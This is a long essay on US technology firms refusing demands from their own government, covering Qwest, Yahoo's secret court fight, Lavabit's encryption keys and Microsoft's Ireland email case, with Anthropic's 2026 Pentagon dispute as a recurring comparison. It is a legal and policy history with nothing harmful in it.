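# When technology firms refuse their own government: what it achieves and what it shows about their loyalty

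## What counts as a firm resisting its own government

Since 2001 several American technology firms have refused demands or contract terms from the United States government. The best known are the telephone company Qwest, the internet company Yahoo, the small email provider Lavabit, Microsoft, Apple, Google and, in 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Some resisted demands for help with surveillance or criminal investigations, and others refused to sell the military what it wanted. Their disputes now serve as evidence on whether a company that controlled something the whole world depended on would serve everyone, even when its own government demanded otherwise.

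The question arises because so much now passes through a few private companies. Samuel, in *The New Writs of Assistance*, observes that network providers and device makers know an enormous amount about people's lives, so governments increasingly ask for their help. Advanced AI extends the problem beyond surveillance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes a dilemma for every state that has no developer of the most capable models. Such a state may come to rely on foreign AI to defend its infrastructure and run its economy, and a foreign government could interrupt the supply. That state would want to know whether its supplier would resist an order to cut it off.

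Some companies have said in advance how they would behave. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called on the technology sector to become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" and to refuse to help attack customers, "regardless of the government that may ask us to do so". Eichensehr (2019), in *Digital Switzerlands*, found the comparison with a sovereign state incomplete because the companies have no territory, countries do not recognise them as equals, and they remain "subject to compulsion wherever they operate".

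### Home government, steward and independent loyalty

A firm's home government is the government of the state where it is based, whose courts and agencies can coerce it. Foreign governments can also press a firm, but it can leave their markets, as Google began to do in China in 2010. Eichensehr recounts that after discovering an attack on its systems, Google announced that it would review its business in China. Two months later it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and sent users to its Hong Kong site. Google could do this because its headquarters were outside the Chinese government's reach. An American firm has no similar way to escape the US government, whose courts can fine the company and its managers and whose agencies are often among its customers. Defying a foreign government is therefore weak evidence of how a firm would treat its own.

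A steward is a body, not necessarily a company, that controls something powerful, here advanced AI, and that others expect to use it for their benefit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers three possible developers of the most advanced systems: large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led partnership of allied states and firms. It argues that company and national projects both have legitimacy problems, because a private actor or a single country would make decisions that affect all of humanity. The choice between these two also matters less than it appears if companies do whatever their home governments tell them, since entrusting AI to such a company would amount to entrusting it to one state.

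Independent loyalty would make the difference. It is a disposition to serve the people a firm owes duties to, even when its home government demands otherwise and refusing would harm the firm. The definition doesn't specify who those people are. An email provider owes something to its subscribers, while a steward of advanced AI would owe something to a far larger group, most of them foreigners. A firm could accept serious harm to itself to protect its compatriots and still offer little protection to anyone else. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in 2026 show this gap. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon, records that the company barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance "of Americans". The same policy let the military use Claude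 to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

Independent loyalty is easy to confuse with obedience to the law. A company that insists on a warrant before it opens a customer's mailbox is resisting the police, but it is also following its own state's rules. A firm can do a good deal for its users within those rules. *Technology Developments in the Law* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, points out that companies standing between investigators and personal data can decide how easy or difficult access will be. But obeying the law is not enough to protect the people a firm serves when the law permits or requires something that harms them. Anthropic took the view that AI makes possible forms of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The government's answer also has force: voters choose the people who write and apply the law, but they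 did not elect the company whose terms of service would add further prohibitions.

Commercial self-interest can produce the same conduct. In June 2013 Edward Snowden began to disclose secret documents about American surveillance, including the role of large internet companies. After that, cooperating with the government did companies commercial harm, and there was "business value in championing privacy", a phrase Eichensehr takes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Rozenshtein (2018) likewise argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* that the companies have both financial and ideological incentives to resist requests for user data. A firm with many foreign customers has reason to sue the government whatever its managers believe, and outsiders often can't tell whether it acted from principle or commercial interest. For a steward, the case that matters is one in which the firm would make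 more money by cooperating.

A firm may also refuse its government because it opposes the party in power. If it would readily give another president what it refuses this one, its refusal is political. President Trump described Anthropic's refusal in those terms in February 2026, calling the firm a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. The court record gives that description little support. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always contained both limits, and defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, before Trump returned to office. But the Pentagon first told the company to remove the limits in autumn 2025, so nobody has seen how Anthropic would answer the same demand from a president it preferred.

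Winning or losing in court does not show whether a firm acted out of loyalty to its users or for profit. When the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in September 2026, the judges said they had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

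### Orders to help and refusals to sell

"Refusal" covers two legally different situations. One is compelled assistance, which is help that a court or agency orders a firm to give under threat of penalty. Suppose police investigating a burglary obtain a court order requiring a maker of electronic door locks to hand over the entry log for one flat, with a fine for each day of delay. The company can comply or ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order, but it cannot lawfully ignore it.

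Refusal to supply means declining to sell at all, or declining the buyer's terms, when no law requires the sale. Suppose an army wants translation software for interrogations, and the developer will license it only for field hospitals. Neither side has a duty to make the deal, and if neither gives way, the army goes elsewhere.

Judges handle the two differently because an order rests on a legal duty that exists whether or not the firm agrees to it. *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the federal appeals court opinion on Lavabit, shows how such a duty works. In June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to collect data about one suspect's emails, such as addresses and times, but not their contents. The order obliged Lavabit to give all the "technical assistance necessary" and allowed it reasonable expenses. Another order that day warned that Lavabit could be punished for criminal contempt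 of court if it disobeyed. The government has a serious case for such powers. Sometimes a single company holds what an investigation needs, and if that company could overrule a judge, the suspect's choice of provider would decide whether the law applied. Delay also does harm, because the FBI permanently lost each day's data while Lavabit held out. Lavabit objected that its encryption keys protected all of its customers, not just the suspect, and the court accepted that exposing one pair of keys could affect more than 400,000 of them.

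When the government buys from a firm, it is a customer, and either side may walk away. Lin (2026), the judge in Anthropic's California suit, wrote in her injunction of 26 March that it did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from moving to other providers. "Everyone, including Anthropic, agrees" that the Pentagon may look for another vendor, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from military systems. The military has good reason to use that freedom, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will be available for every lawful mission, and a seller's conditions can work like a veto. In court, the parties fought over how far the government could go beyond taking its business elsewhere.

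A government can also respond to a refusal to supply by compelling the firm to assist. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government commandeer private production in emergencies, to obtain Claude without the limits. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the threat as a claim of sovereign authority, under which a private company may not withhold uses that the state calls lawful. That may read too much into a bargaining position, since Hegseth eventually did the opposite and excluded the company as a security risk. But the threat shows that a firm's freedom not to sell can depend on whether officials choose to use their powers.

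### From silent compliance to open disobedience

Between agreeing and refusing lie several other responses. They run roughly as follows, from least to most defiant.

1. Silent compliance: the firm does as the government asks and tells nobody. After the attacks of September 2001, telecommunications companies and others volunteered help beyond their legal obligations.
2. Private negotiation: the firm objects and bargains out of public view. Amodei and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026, although by January both sides were also airing the dispute in public.
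3. A court challenge: the firm asks a judge to cancel or limit the demand, or the secrecy around it. In June 2013 Google asked the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance for permission to publish the number of orders it received. Four other companies brought similar challenges, and a compromise in January 2014 let them disclose more.
4. Public refusal: the firm announces that it will not do what the government wants. Amodei declared on 26 February 2026 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it sought.
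5. Withdrawal or closure: the firm stops offering the product, or shuts down, so that it has nothing further to provide.
6. Disobedience of a final order: the firm has used up its appeals, still refuses, and takes the punishment.

The ranking measures how defiant a response is, not how effective it is. A quiet lawsuit may win more for users than a loud statement. Firms also combine responses, and some of their actions don't fit the list. Rozenshtein describes "technological unilateralism", in which a company designs its products to make surveillance harder before any particular demand arrives. *Internet technology companies as evidence intermediaries*, a study of how companies answer search warrants, found that their responses did not divide neatly into cooperation and resistance. Many were makeshift ways of handling warrants that were vaguely worded or impossible to carry out.

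The least defiant responses are also the hardest to observe. Reason's *Just How Much Did Tech Companies Play Footsie With the NSA?* (2013) noted that companies could contest secret surveillance orders only through a secret process. The surveillance court received 1,856 requests in 2012 and approved all but one, which the government withdrew. Outsiders might be unable to tell a company that fought hard in that court and lost from one that had never objected.

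None of the seven firms disobeyed a final order, meaning one that had survived appeal, though Lavabit came close. On 1 August 2013 a district judge ordered the company to surrender its encryption keys by the next afternoon. Its owner, Ladar Levison, gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day from 5 August, and two days later Levison supplied the keys in usable form and then closed the service. Lavabit had defied a binding order for several days, and Judge Agee and his two colleagues upheld the contempt finding on appeal the following April, but Levison had given up the keys before he appealed.

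### Three questions for comparing the cases

Because the firms faced such different demands, it helps to ask the same three questions about each: what the government demanded, what the firm lost by refusing, and whether the government got what it wanted anyway.

Refusals differ in what the government demanded. An order for one suspect's data, an order to write new software and a contract clause covering every future military use are very different demands, even if newspapers report all of them as a clash between a company and the state. Refusals also differ in whether the firm objected to the whole demand or only a small part of it. Anthropic, for example, agreed to drop most of its restrictions and kept two.

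The cost to the firm is harder to establish, because the parties have reason to exaggerate or minimise it and even judges disagree. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the measures against Anthropic threatened to cripple the company. The appeals court in Washington, handling a parallel case under a different statute, wrote at an early stage of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even a firm that is free to refuse a sale may lose much more than that sale. On 25 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the government can keep requiring contractors to stop using Anthropic's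 products in their federal work.

The remaining question is whether the government can get what one firm refused from another supplier or by another method. Where that is quick and cheap, a refusal may keep the firm from taking part but change little for the people it meant to protect. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised its concerns. Compelled assistance may be harder to replace, since investigators usually turn to a company because it alone holds what they need. In Lavabit's case, they had to wait for the keys, and six weeks of data on the suspect were gone by the time they got them. But in Apple's 2016 dispute over a locked iPhone, the Justice Department dropped its demand on the eve of a court hearing because it had paid a private party for a tool that could open the phone.

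## Surveillance demands on Qwest, Yahoo and Lavabit, 2001–2014

In the years after September 2001, companies usually could not say publicly whether they had resisted a surveillance demand or complied with it. Most of what outsiders know about Qwest, Yahoo and Lavabit comes from leaks to newspapers, one executive's criminal trial and court files that stayed sealed for months or years.

### Qwest and the carriers that cooperated

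USA Today's *NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (2006) disclosed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had secretly collected the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied the records. The agency reportedly searched them for patterns that might reveal terrorists, but did not listen to the calls. BellSouth and Verizon denied handing over records in bulk, and readers could not check either account because the programme was classified.

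Qwest, based in Denver, was the only major carrier that declined. According to Democracy Now!'s *Telecom Companies Helped NSA Spy on Millions of US Citizens* (2006), it asked the NSA to get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that oversees such surveillance, and the agency refused. Qwest seems to have objected more to the lack of a court order than to the collection itself, and might well have complied if a judge had approved. Its refusal also did little to limit the NSA's collection, because the other three carriers were the country's largest and their records would have included many calls to and from Qwest's customers.

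Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had punished the company for an earlier refusal. In April 2007 a Denver jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling $52 million of stock in 2001 when he knew that Qwest was struggling to meet its financial targets. His lawyers had wanted to argue that he was optimistic because he expected large secret contracts. According to court filings unsealed that October and described in the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, the NSA approached Qwest more than six months before the September 2001 attacks, the company's top lawyer thought the request illegal, and the government cancelled a contract in retaliation.

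Some of the evidence fits this account. Nacchio went to NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001 to discuss a $100 million project, and the agency awarded the contract to other companies that July. According to 5280's *Nacchio, Qwest and NSA Warrantless Surveillance Demands*, the filings also mention a second topic at the meeting, which Nacchio repeatedly refused to go along with, but censors removed every description of it. James Payne, who handled Qwest's government business and went with him, recalled that Nacchio had called it a legal issue and might have agreed if he could find a lawful way. Payne also remembered a feeling that frustrating the NSA would frustrate other agencies.

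But a fear of losing business does not prove that officials took it away. Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), quoting the Washington Post, reports that prosecutors produced a document showing Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group that won the contract. Prosecutors also said that Payne's testimony contradicted Nacchio's version of the February meeting. Henson wrote in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (2007) that the government's documents refuted the claim. That is too strong, because officials could have punished Qwest by reducing its share of the contract. Still, Qwest's place on the winning team is hard to reconcile with the complete exclusion Nacchio described, and he had an obvious reason to claim it because he was trying to avoid prison.

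Unlike Anthropic in 2026, Nacchio never got a ruling on whether the government had retaliated. The trial judge kept the evidence of retaliation from the jury. On appeal, a panel voted 2–1 to order a new trial because the judge had excluded an expert witness, but it found no error in his exclusion of the classified material (McConnell, 2008). The panel reasoned that an executive who holds important information he may not disclose must refrain from trading, so the secret contracts would not have excused Nacchio's stock sales even if everything he said about them was true. The full appeals court later restored the conviction.

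The carriers that reportedly cooperated faced a different risk, because their customers sued them. Congress removed that risk in the FISA Amendments Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 10 July 2008. The Act protected companies from lawsuits over help they had given between September 2001 and January 2007, provided the Attorney General certified that they had received written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the main group of suits in June 2009. Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that a company asked for help in an emergency can't easily investigate whether the government's lawyers are right, and that it will hesitate next time if it faces ruinous damages for trusting them. But the immunity also meant that Qwest's caution left it no safer from these lawsuits than the carriers that had cooperated.

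### Yahoo's secret lawsuit

Yahoo resisted under a statute that let it challenge the government's orders in court. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise up to a year of surveillance, without individual warrants, of people "reasonably believed" to be outside the United States. They could then issue directives ordering communications companies to help.

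Olsen (2008), in *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen*, gave the Justice Department's account of what followed and attached the letters the two sides exchanged. The government served its directives on Yahoo on 8 November 2007. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, replied the same day that the company would not comply "absent a Court Order compelling such assistance". He gave four reasons:

- The surveillance could sweep in Americans living abroad, and Americans at home who wrote to people abroad, without a warrant.
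- The Act provided too little judicial review, and the review could come after the surveillance had started.
- Foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, when Yahoo thought the Constitution might require it to be the main one.
- The Act's protection from lawsuits would expire in February 2008, while the directives could run for a year. Yahoo pointed to the suits against the telephone carriers and wanted the firmer immunity that came with a court order.

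The last reason complicates any account of Yahoo as a defender of its users' privacy. The company was also protecting itself.

On 21 November the government asked the surveillance court to compel Yahoo. It argued, among other things, that a company could not assert its customers' constitutional rights. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* treats this argument as an attempt to stop the case from being heard. The court let Yahoo make its arguments but rejected them. On 25 April 2008 it issued a 98-page opinion finding the directives lawful and ordered the company to comply "forthwith".

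Secrecy made even reading the ruling difficult. Zwillinger inspected a redacted copy at the Justice Department on 29 April and was told not to take notes on the page describing the kinds of help Yahoo would have to give. Yahoo itself first saw the ruling on 5 May. The government wanted an answer by six o'clock that evening but agreed to wait one more day. On 6 May Yahoo answered that it would not begin complying until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during an appeal.

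The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008), filed on 9 May, asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still had not begun to comply 24 hours later. The fine would have been $1.75 million for the first week and would have totalled about $7.2 billion by the end of the twelfth, which the NZ Herald, reprinting a Washington Post article, equates with Yahoo's revenue for 2008. The court never imposed it. The court refused the suspension, also on 9 May, and Yahoo (2008) reported to the judges that it began surveillance on 12 May, when it received the order, and within two days had covered every account on the government's list that matched one on its system.

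The Justice Department defended the motion by saying that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost and disobeyed. That is a fair description of the sequence. In *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (Timberg, 2014), Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, says that companies often have to comply while they appeal. Yahoo had nonetheless delayed the surveillance of its users by six months.

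Yahoo lost the appeal on 22 August 2008. In *In re Directives*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review first sided with Yahoo on a point that would be useful to other companies, holding that a provider could challenge a directive under the Act on behalf of its customers. It then ruled that the Constitution's warrant requirement does not apply to national security surveillance aimed at foreign powers or their agents abroad, reasoning that waiting for warrants would probably keep the government from getting information it needed quickly. Such surveillance still had to be reasonable, and the judges weighed the intrusion against a government interest "of the highest order of magnitude". They also considered several safeguards, including rules for choosing targets, limits on keeping Americans' data, and a requirement that the Attorney General find probable cause before the government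 targeted an American abroad.

The judges wrote that Yahoo had "presented no evidence of any actual harm" and that they would not assume officials would act in bad faith. But Yahoo had to show that the programme was dangerous without seeing all of its safeguards, some of which were in a classified filing available to the judges but not to the company.

The court recorded that Yahoo also limited its claims to harm that "United States persons" might suffer, although the programme mainly targeted foreigners abroad. The Washington Post article in the NZ Herald states that the lack of warrants for people outside the country bothered Yahoo most, but Zwillinger's letter raises the problem only for American citizens. The choice may have been tactical, whatever Yahoo's managers thought of their foreign customers. American courts have generally not extended the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable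 searches, to foreigners abroad, so an argument on their behalf would probably have failed.

Yahoo's appeal strengthened the government's position. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The ruling became part of the legal basis for PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained communications from Yahoo and other American internet companies. Congress did tighten one of the rules Yahoo had criticised, through the FISA Amendments Act. Garre (2008), in *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc*, sent the judges the newly signed Act while the appeal was pending. The Act required a judge, not just the Attorney General, to find that an American abroad was a foreign agent before the government could target them, according to ODNI (2014), a statement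 from the intelligence director's office and the Justice Department. The change did nothing for foreigners, and nothing in the record indicates that Yahoo's challenge caused it.

### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, received his orders in June 2013, three weeks after the first Snowden disclosures. Rosenzweig (2014) notes in *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* that Snowden had allegedly used the service. The FBI could lawfully collect only the addresses, times and similar details of one suspect's emails. But Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its servers and all its users with the same five pairs of keys, one for each mail protocol it supported. When Levison let the FBI attach its monitoring device in July, the device recorded mostly unreadable data, and agents could not separate the suspect's traffic from anyone else's. With the private keys, they could have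 read every user's traffic.

On 13 July, two weeks after the order, Levison offered instead to collect the suspect's data himself, which might have spared his other users. For $2,000 he would deliver the data at the end of the 60-day surveillance period, or when his schedule allowed, and for another $1,500 he would provide daily updates. The government replied that it needed the data in real time, and Agee observed that it would also have had no way to verify what he supplied. The district judge accepted that the keys would give investigators the practical ability to read everyone's mail, but thought it reasonable to believe that they would collect only what the order allowed.

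Levison closed Lavabit after surrendering the keys, so nobody could use them to read new messages there. Depending on how a system is set up, however, a key may also unlock traffic recorded earlier. The closure ended his business and left his customers without their email service. In a statement on the company's website, he wrote that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but he did not reveal what had led him to close it.

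The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand a company's master keys. Levison had represented himself at a hearing in July 2013 and objected to the keys order in only one sentence, about the security of his network. At the next hearing, Lavabit conceded that the government was entitled to the information it sought. The court therefore refused to consider the arguments that his lawyers developed for the appeal. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* found little in the opinion to show how the judges would have ruled if Lavabit had raised those arguments in time. The case gave other email providers no new protection, but it showed them why they should hire a lawyer early.

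### Gag orders and the Snowden disclosures

Secrecy orders took away much of the commercial reason to resist. When the review court published its Yahoo opinion in January 2009, it removed the company's name and warned that anyone who disclosed the name could face criminal penalties. The government's contempt motion was to stay classified until 2033. Yahoo's customers could not know that the company had fought for them, or that it was now handing over some of their messages. Because of this secrecy, the known refusals may be unrepresentative. The orders could also conflict with a company's other duties: as the NZ Herald's article points out, securities law would have required Yahoo to tell its shareholders about large fines, while the court's secrecy rules prohibited it from discussing the case. The government did have a real reason for the secrecy, since a target who learns that Yahoo is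 cooperating can switch to another provider.

Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 made it a commercial risk for companies to be seen cooperating with surveillance. Press reports named Yahoo and other companies as participants in PRISM and suggested that the NSA could reach directly into their systems. The companies denied it but were not free to describe what they actually did. The government's usual reassurance that the programme targeted only foreigners did not help companies with customers abroad. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, partly because of concerns about American surveillance.

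In 2013, after the leaks, Yahoo asked the surveillance court to unseal its case, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014). When the documents came out on 11 September 2014, Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, called the release "an important win for transparency". Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate quoted in Jobs & Hire's *U.S. Threatened Hefty Fines To Make Yahoo Hand Over User Data* (2014), said that such threats of fines had until then been "mostly hearsay". The New York Times' *Government's Threat of Daily Fine for Yahoo Shows Aggressive Push for Data* called the files perhaps the clearest corroboration yet that internet companies had not given the government direct access to vast amounts of data. That December, Yahoo was still disputing what should remain secret.

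By then Yahoo had good commercial reasons to publicise the fight, but when it began resisting in 2007 it could expect no credit from customers, who might never have learned of it. Fear of being sued gave it a selfish reason to insist on a court order, but it could have had that order, and the immunity that came with it, by complying on 25 April 2008. Instead, it resisted for another 17 days and appealed.

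## Microsoft and the emails stored in Ireland, 2013–2018

Microsoft fought its case in open court, unlike Yahoo, which had to fight in secret. Other companies, civil liberties groups and foreign governments filed briefs. The case began in December 2013, six months after the first Snowden disclosures, and concerned one email account that federal investigators linked to drug trafficking. By the time the Supreme Court dismissed it in April 2018, Congress had changed the law and the government had a new warrant for the same emails.

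### The warrant and what Microsoft withheld

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what investigators need to make a company hand over customers' data. The Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the federal appeals court's main opinion, describes the requirements as a pyramid. Basic subscriber details require only a subpoena, which an agency can issue without showing probable cause. Other records require a court order based on specific facts. To read recent emails, or older ones without notifying the customer, the government needs a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause.

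On 4 December 2013 Magistrate Judge James Francis issued such a warrant in New York for an MSN.com account. It covered every email since the customer had opened the account, along with address books, pictures and payment details. The government served it at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin. The company stored customers' email near where they said they lived, which made the service faster, but it did not verify those locations. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted most of its US copies. Staff in the United States could still retrieve the emails with a database program. Microsoft declined to retrieve them and asked Francis to quash that part of the warrant.

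### A subpoena by another name, or a search in Ireland

The government argued that the location of the emails was irrelevant. A subpoena obliges its recipient to produce records it controls, wherever it keeps them. In 1983 the same appeals court had made a Swiss commodities trader, Marc Rich & Co., produce business records held abroad, and other courts had ordered banks to do so even when this might break foreign law. Prosecutors maintained that a warrant under the 1986 Act worked the same way, because it required a company to disclose information rather than sending officers to search a building, so no American agent would enter Ireland.

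They also had practical reasons. A drug dealer in Ohio could put his emails out of reach by telling Microsoft that he lived in Dublin. Investigators could ask a foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but the process was slow, and the United States had no such treaty with many countries.

Microsoft first relied on the word "warrant", because warrants have traditionally authorised searches only on American territory. Courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The company also distinguished a firm's own records from letters it holds for someone else. On this view, if Microsoft copied a customer's emails in Dublin on prosecutors' orders, it would be searching in Ireland as the government's agent.

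That raised the question of Irish sovereignty. Ireland filed a brief in December 2014 and, as Carney (2017) notes in an opinion, did not give up its claim to control data on its soil. It offered to consider a treaty request "as expeditiously as possible". The offer weakens the charge that Microsoft was simply shielding a suspect, since the American government had another way to seek the emails. But a treaty request would have left the decision to Irish authorities, even though an American judge had already found probable cause.

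### Two losses, a win and a tie

Francis ruled for the government in 2014, and Chief District Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision after a hearing. She then held Microsoft in civil contempt, but only because both sides had asked her to, to make sure the appeals court could hear the case. Neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court mentions any fine like those that Lavabit and Yahoo faced, so the contempt finding is poor evidence of how much Microsoft was willing to suffer.

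On 14 July 2016 three appeals judges decided unanimously for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney's majority opinion followed a two-step test from earlier Supreme Court decisions:

1. Did Congress mean the warrant provisions to apply abroad? The government conceded that it did not.
2. Would enforcing this warrant count as applying them abroad? The answer depended on the statute's "focus", meaning the interest that Congress was mainly trying to protect or regulate.

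Carney found that the statute's focus was users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would gain access to the emails. The government thought the focus was disclosure, which would happen in the United States. The outcome depended almost entirely on which focus the judges chose, and they could find little guidance in the statute's text because Congress had written it in 1986, before the World Wide Web existed.

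Lynch (2016), the third judge on the panel, agreed with the result but disputed the view of Microsoft as a defender of privacy. Investigators had met the standard that would let them break into a suspect's home, and Microsoft did not claim that the Constitution would protect the same emails on a server in Redmond. Under the ruling, a customer's privacy depended on "the business decisions of a private corporation". No American warrant could reach the emails while they stayed in Ireland, even if they contained evidence of a terrorist plot, but they would lose that protection if Microsoft moved them to America to save money.

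Lynch also pointed out that the ruling helped only foreigners and Americans who claimed to live abroad, because Microsoft kept the mail of customers who said they lived in the United States on American servers. Unusually, Microsoft had won a rule that mainly protected people outside the country, whereas Yahoo had limited its constitutional claims to harm that Americans might suffer. But the protection depended on where the mail was stored, and Microsoft would presumably have handed over a foreigner's emails from a server in Redmond. The company also had a great deal of foreign business to protect. By its own count, more than a billion customers and 20 million businesses used its online services, which it ran from data centres in 40 countries.

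The government asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 24 January 2017 the Second Circuit (2017) split 4–4 on the request, which left the ruling in place. Lynch and the third member of the original panel, a visiting district judge, were not eligible to vote.

The four dissenters thought the majority had misunderstood how computers store information. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that privacy has no location, and that to comply Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond, Washington". Judge José Cabranes wrote that major providers had already cut back their cooperation with the police because of the ruling. Many providers split one customer's data among several data centres and move it automatically, and some can't tell which country the data is in. Google alone had received 3,716 warrants covering 9,412 accounts in the second half of 2015.

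Carney replied that nobody disputed where these particular emails were. She added that the dissenters' position would expose even an Irish citizen who opened an account in Ireland with an Irish company. If the company had an American branch, a warrant served on that branch could reach the emails in Ireland, even if handing them over broke Irish law. Other countries might then claim the same power over Americans' emails, a risk that Jacobs himself wanted Congress to consider. Both sides' criticisms were sound, because the majority made too much depend on where a company kept its servers and the dissenters gave little weight to the country where the customer lived.

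Carney mentioned that the Act lets companies voluntarily hand over emails in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Cabranes objected that this entrusted national security to the good faith of internet companies. He wrote sarcastically that she must think Microsoft "an atypically unpatriotic service provider" and other companies too virtuous to put business ahead of public safety. Carney noted Microsoft's explanation that it chose storage locations "not at whim, but for competitive commercial reasons". She found no sign that it had picked Ireland to frustrate the police, but she did not defend the company as a champion of its users.

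### How Congress ended the case

The Supreme Court agreed in October 2017 to hear the government's appeal. Ireland, the United Kingdom and the European Commission each filed a brief supporting neither side. The court heard argument on 27 February 2018. Shearman & Sterling, a law firm that followed the case, thought the justices appeared divided.

The Supreme Court never had to rule on the dispute. On 23 March 2018 President Trump signed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, as part of a large spending bill, and the government soon obtained a new warrant for the same material. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), issued on 17 April, the Court found that no dispute remained and dismissed the case as moot. It set aside the appeals court's judgment and told that court to set aside the contempt finding and the 2014 ruling against Microsoft, so neither side gained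 a precedent.

The central provision of the U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need whatever subpoena, order or warrant the older law required. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* maintains that the Act "simply clarified" existing law. The government had argued for that reading of the law throughout the litigation, but in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the appeals court covers, the Act replaced a binding decision to the contrary.

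The Act also gives providers a way to object. Within 14 days of receiving a demand for the contents of communications, a company may ask a court to quash or modify it. The company must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a "United States person" (a category that includes citizens and permanent residents) nor living in the country, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge can grant the request only after finding that:

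- disclosure would in fact break that government's law;
- the customer is not a United States person and does not live in the United States;
- the interests of justice favour the company, considering such things as the importance of the evidence, the foreign government's interests, the penalties the company might face and whether investigators could get the information another way.

While the judge decides, the company must preserve the data but normally need not hand it over.

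A foreign government qualifies only if it has signed an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. These agreements are the Act's third main element. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that foreign police who wanted data held in America previously had to go through the US government. Under an agreement, they can send orders straight to the American company. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's consent, must first certify that the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, and no court may review that judgement. Each foreign order must concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. It may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The Act does not require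 the United States to make a matching promise about the other country's citizens.

The right to object is weaker than it looks because it depends on a conflict between American and foreign law, and a country that signs an agreement must remove legal barriers that would stop providers from answering American demands. Companies should therefore seldom find a conflict in the only countries for which they can use the new procedure. For all other countries, Bitkower and Orpett explain, the Act relies on an ambiguous clause that preserves whatever power judges already had to consider foreign law. According to an article from Lawfare (2018), the new procedure has little purpose "except as a symbolic gesture", since courts could already weigh foreign interests without it.

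The procedure could not have helped the customer in Microsoft's case, because no country had signed an agreement when the government obtained its new warrant. The Cross-Border Data Forum later questioned whether the European Union as a whole could qualify, though it thought individual member states could.

### Defeat, settlement or success?

Microsoft publicly supported the CLOUD Act, so it is hard to call the outcome a simple defeat. Parts of the industry had wanted legislation for some time. After the tied vote, BSA, a software trade group that had filed a brief supporting Microsoft, urged Congress to update the 1986 law (*New Irish Warrant Case Decision*, 2017). Microsoft also agreed that the Supreme Court case was moot, although The Media Institute (2018) reports that the company attached a condition.

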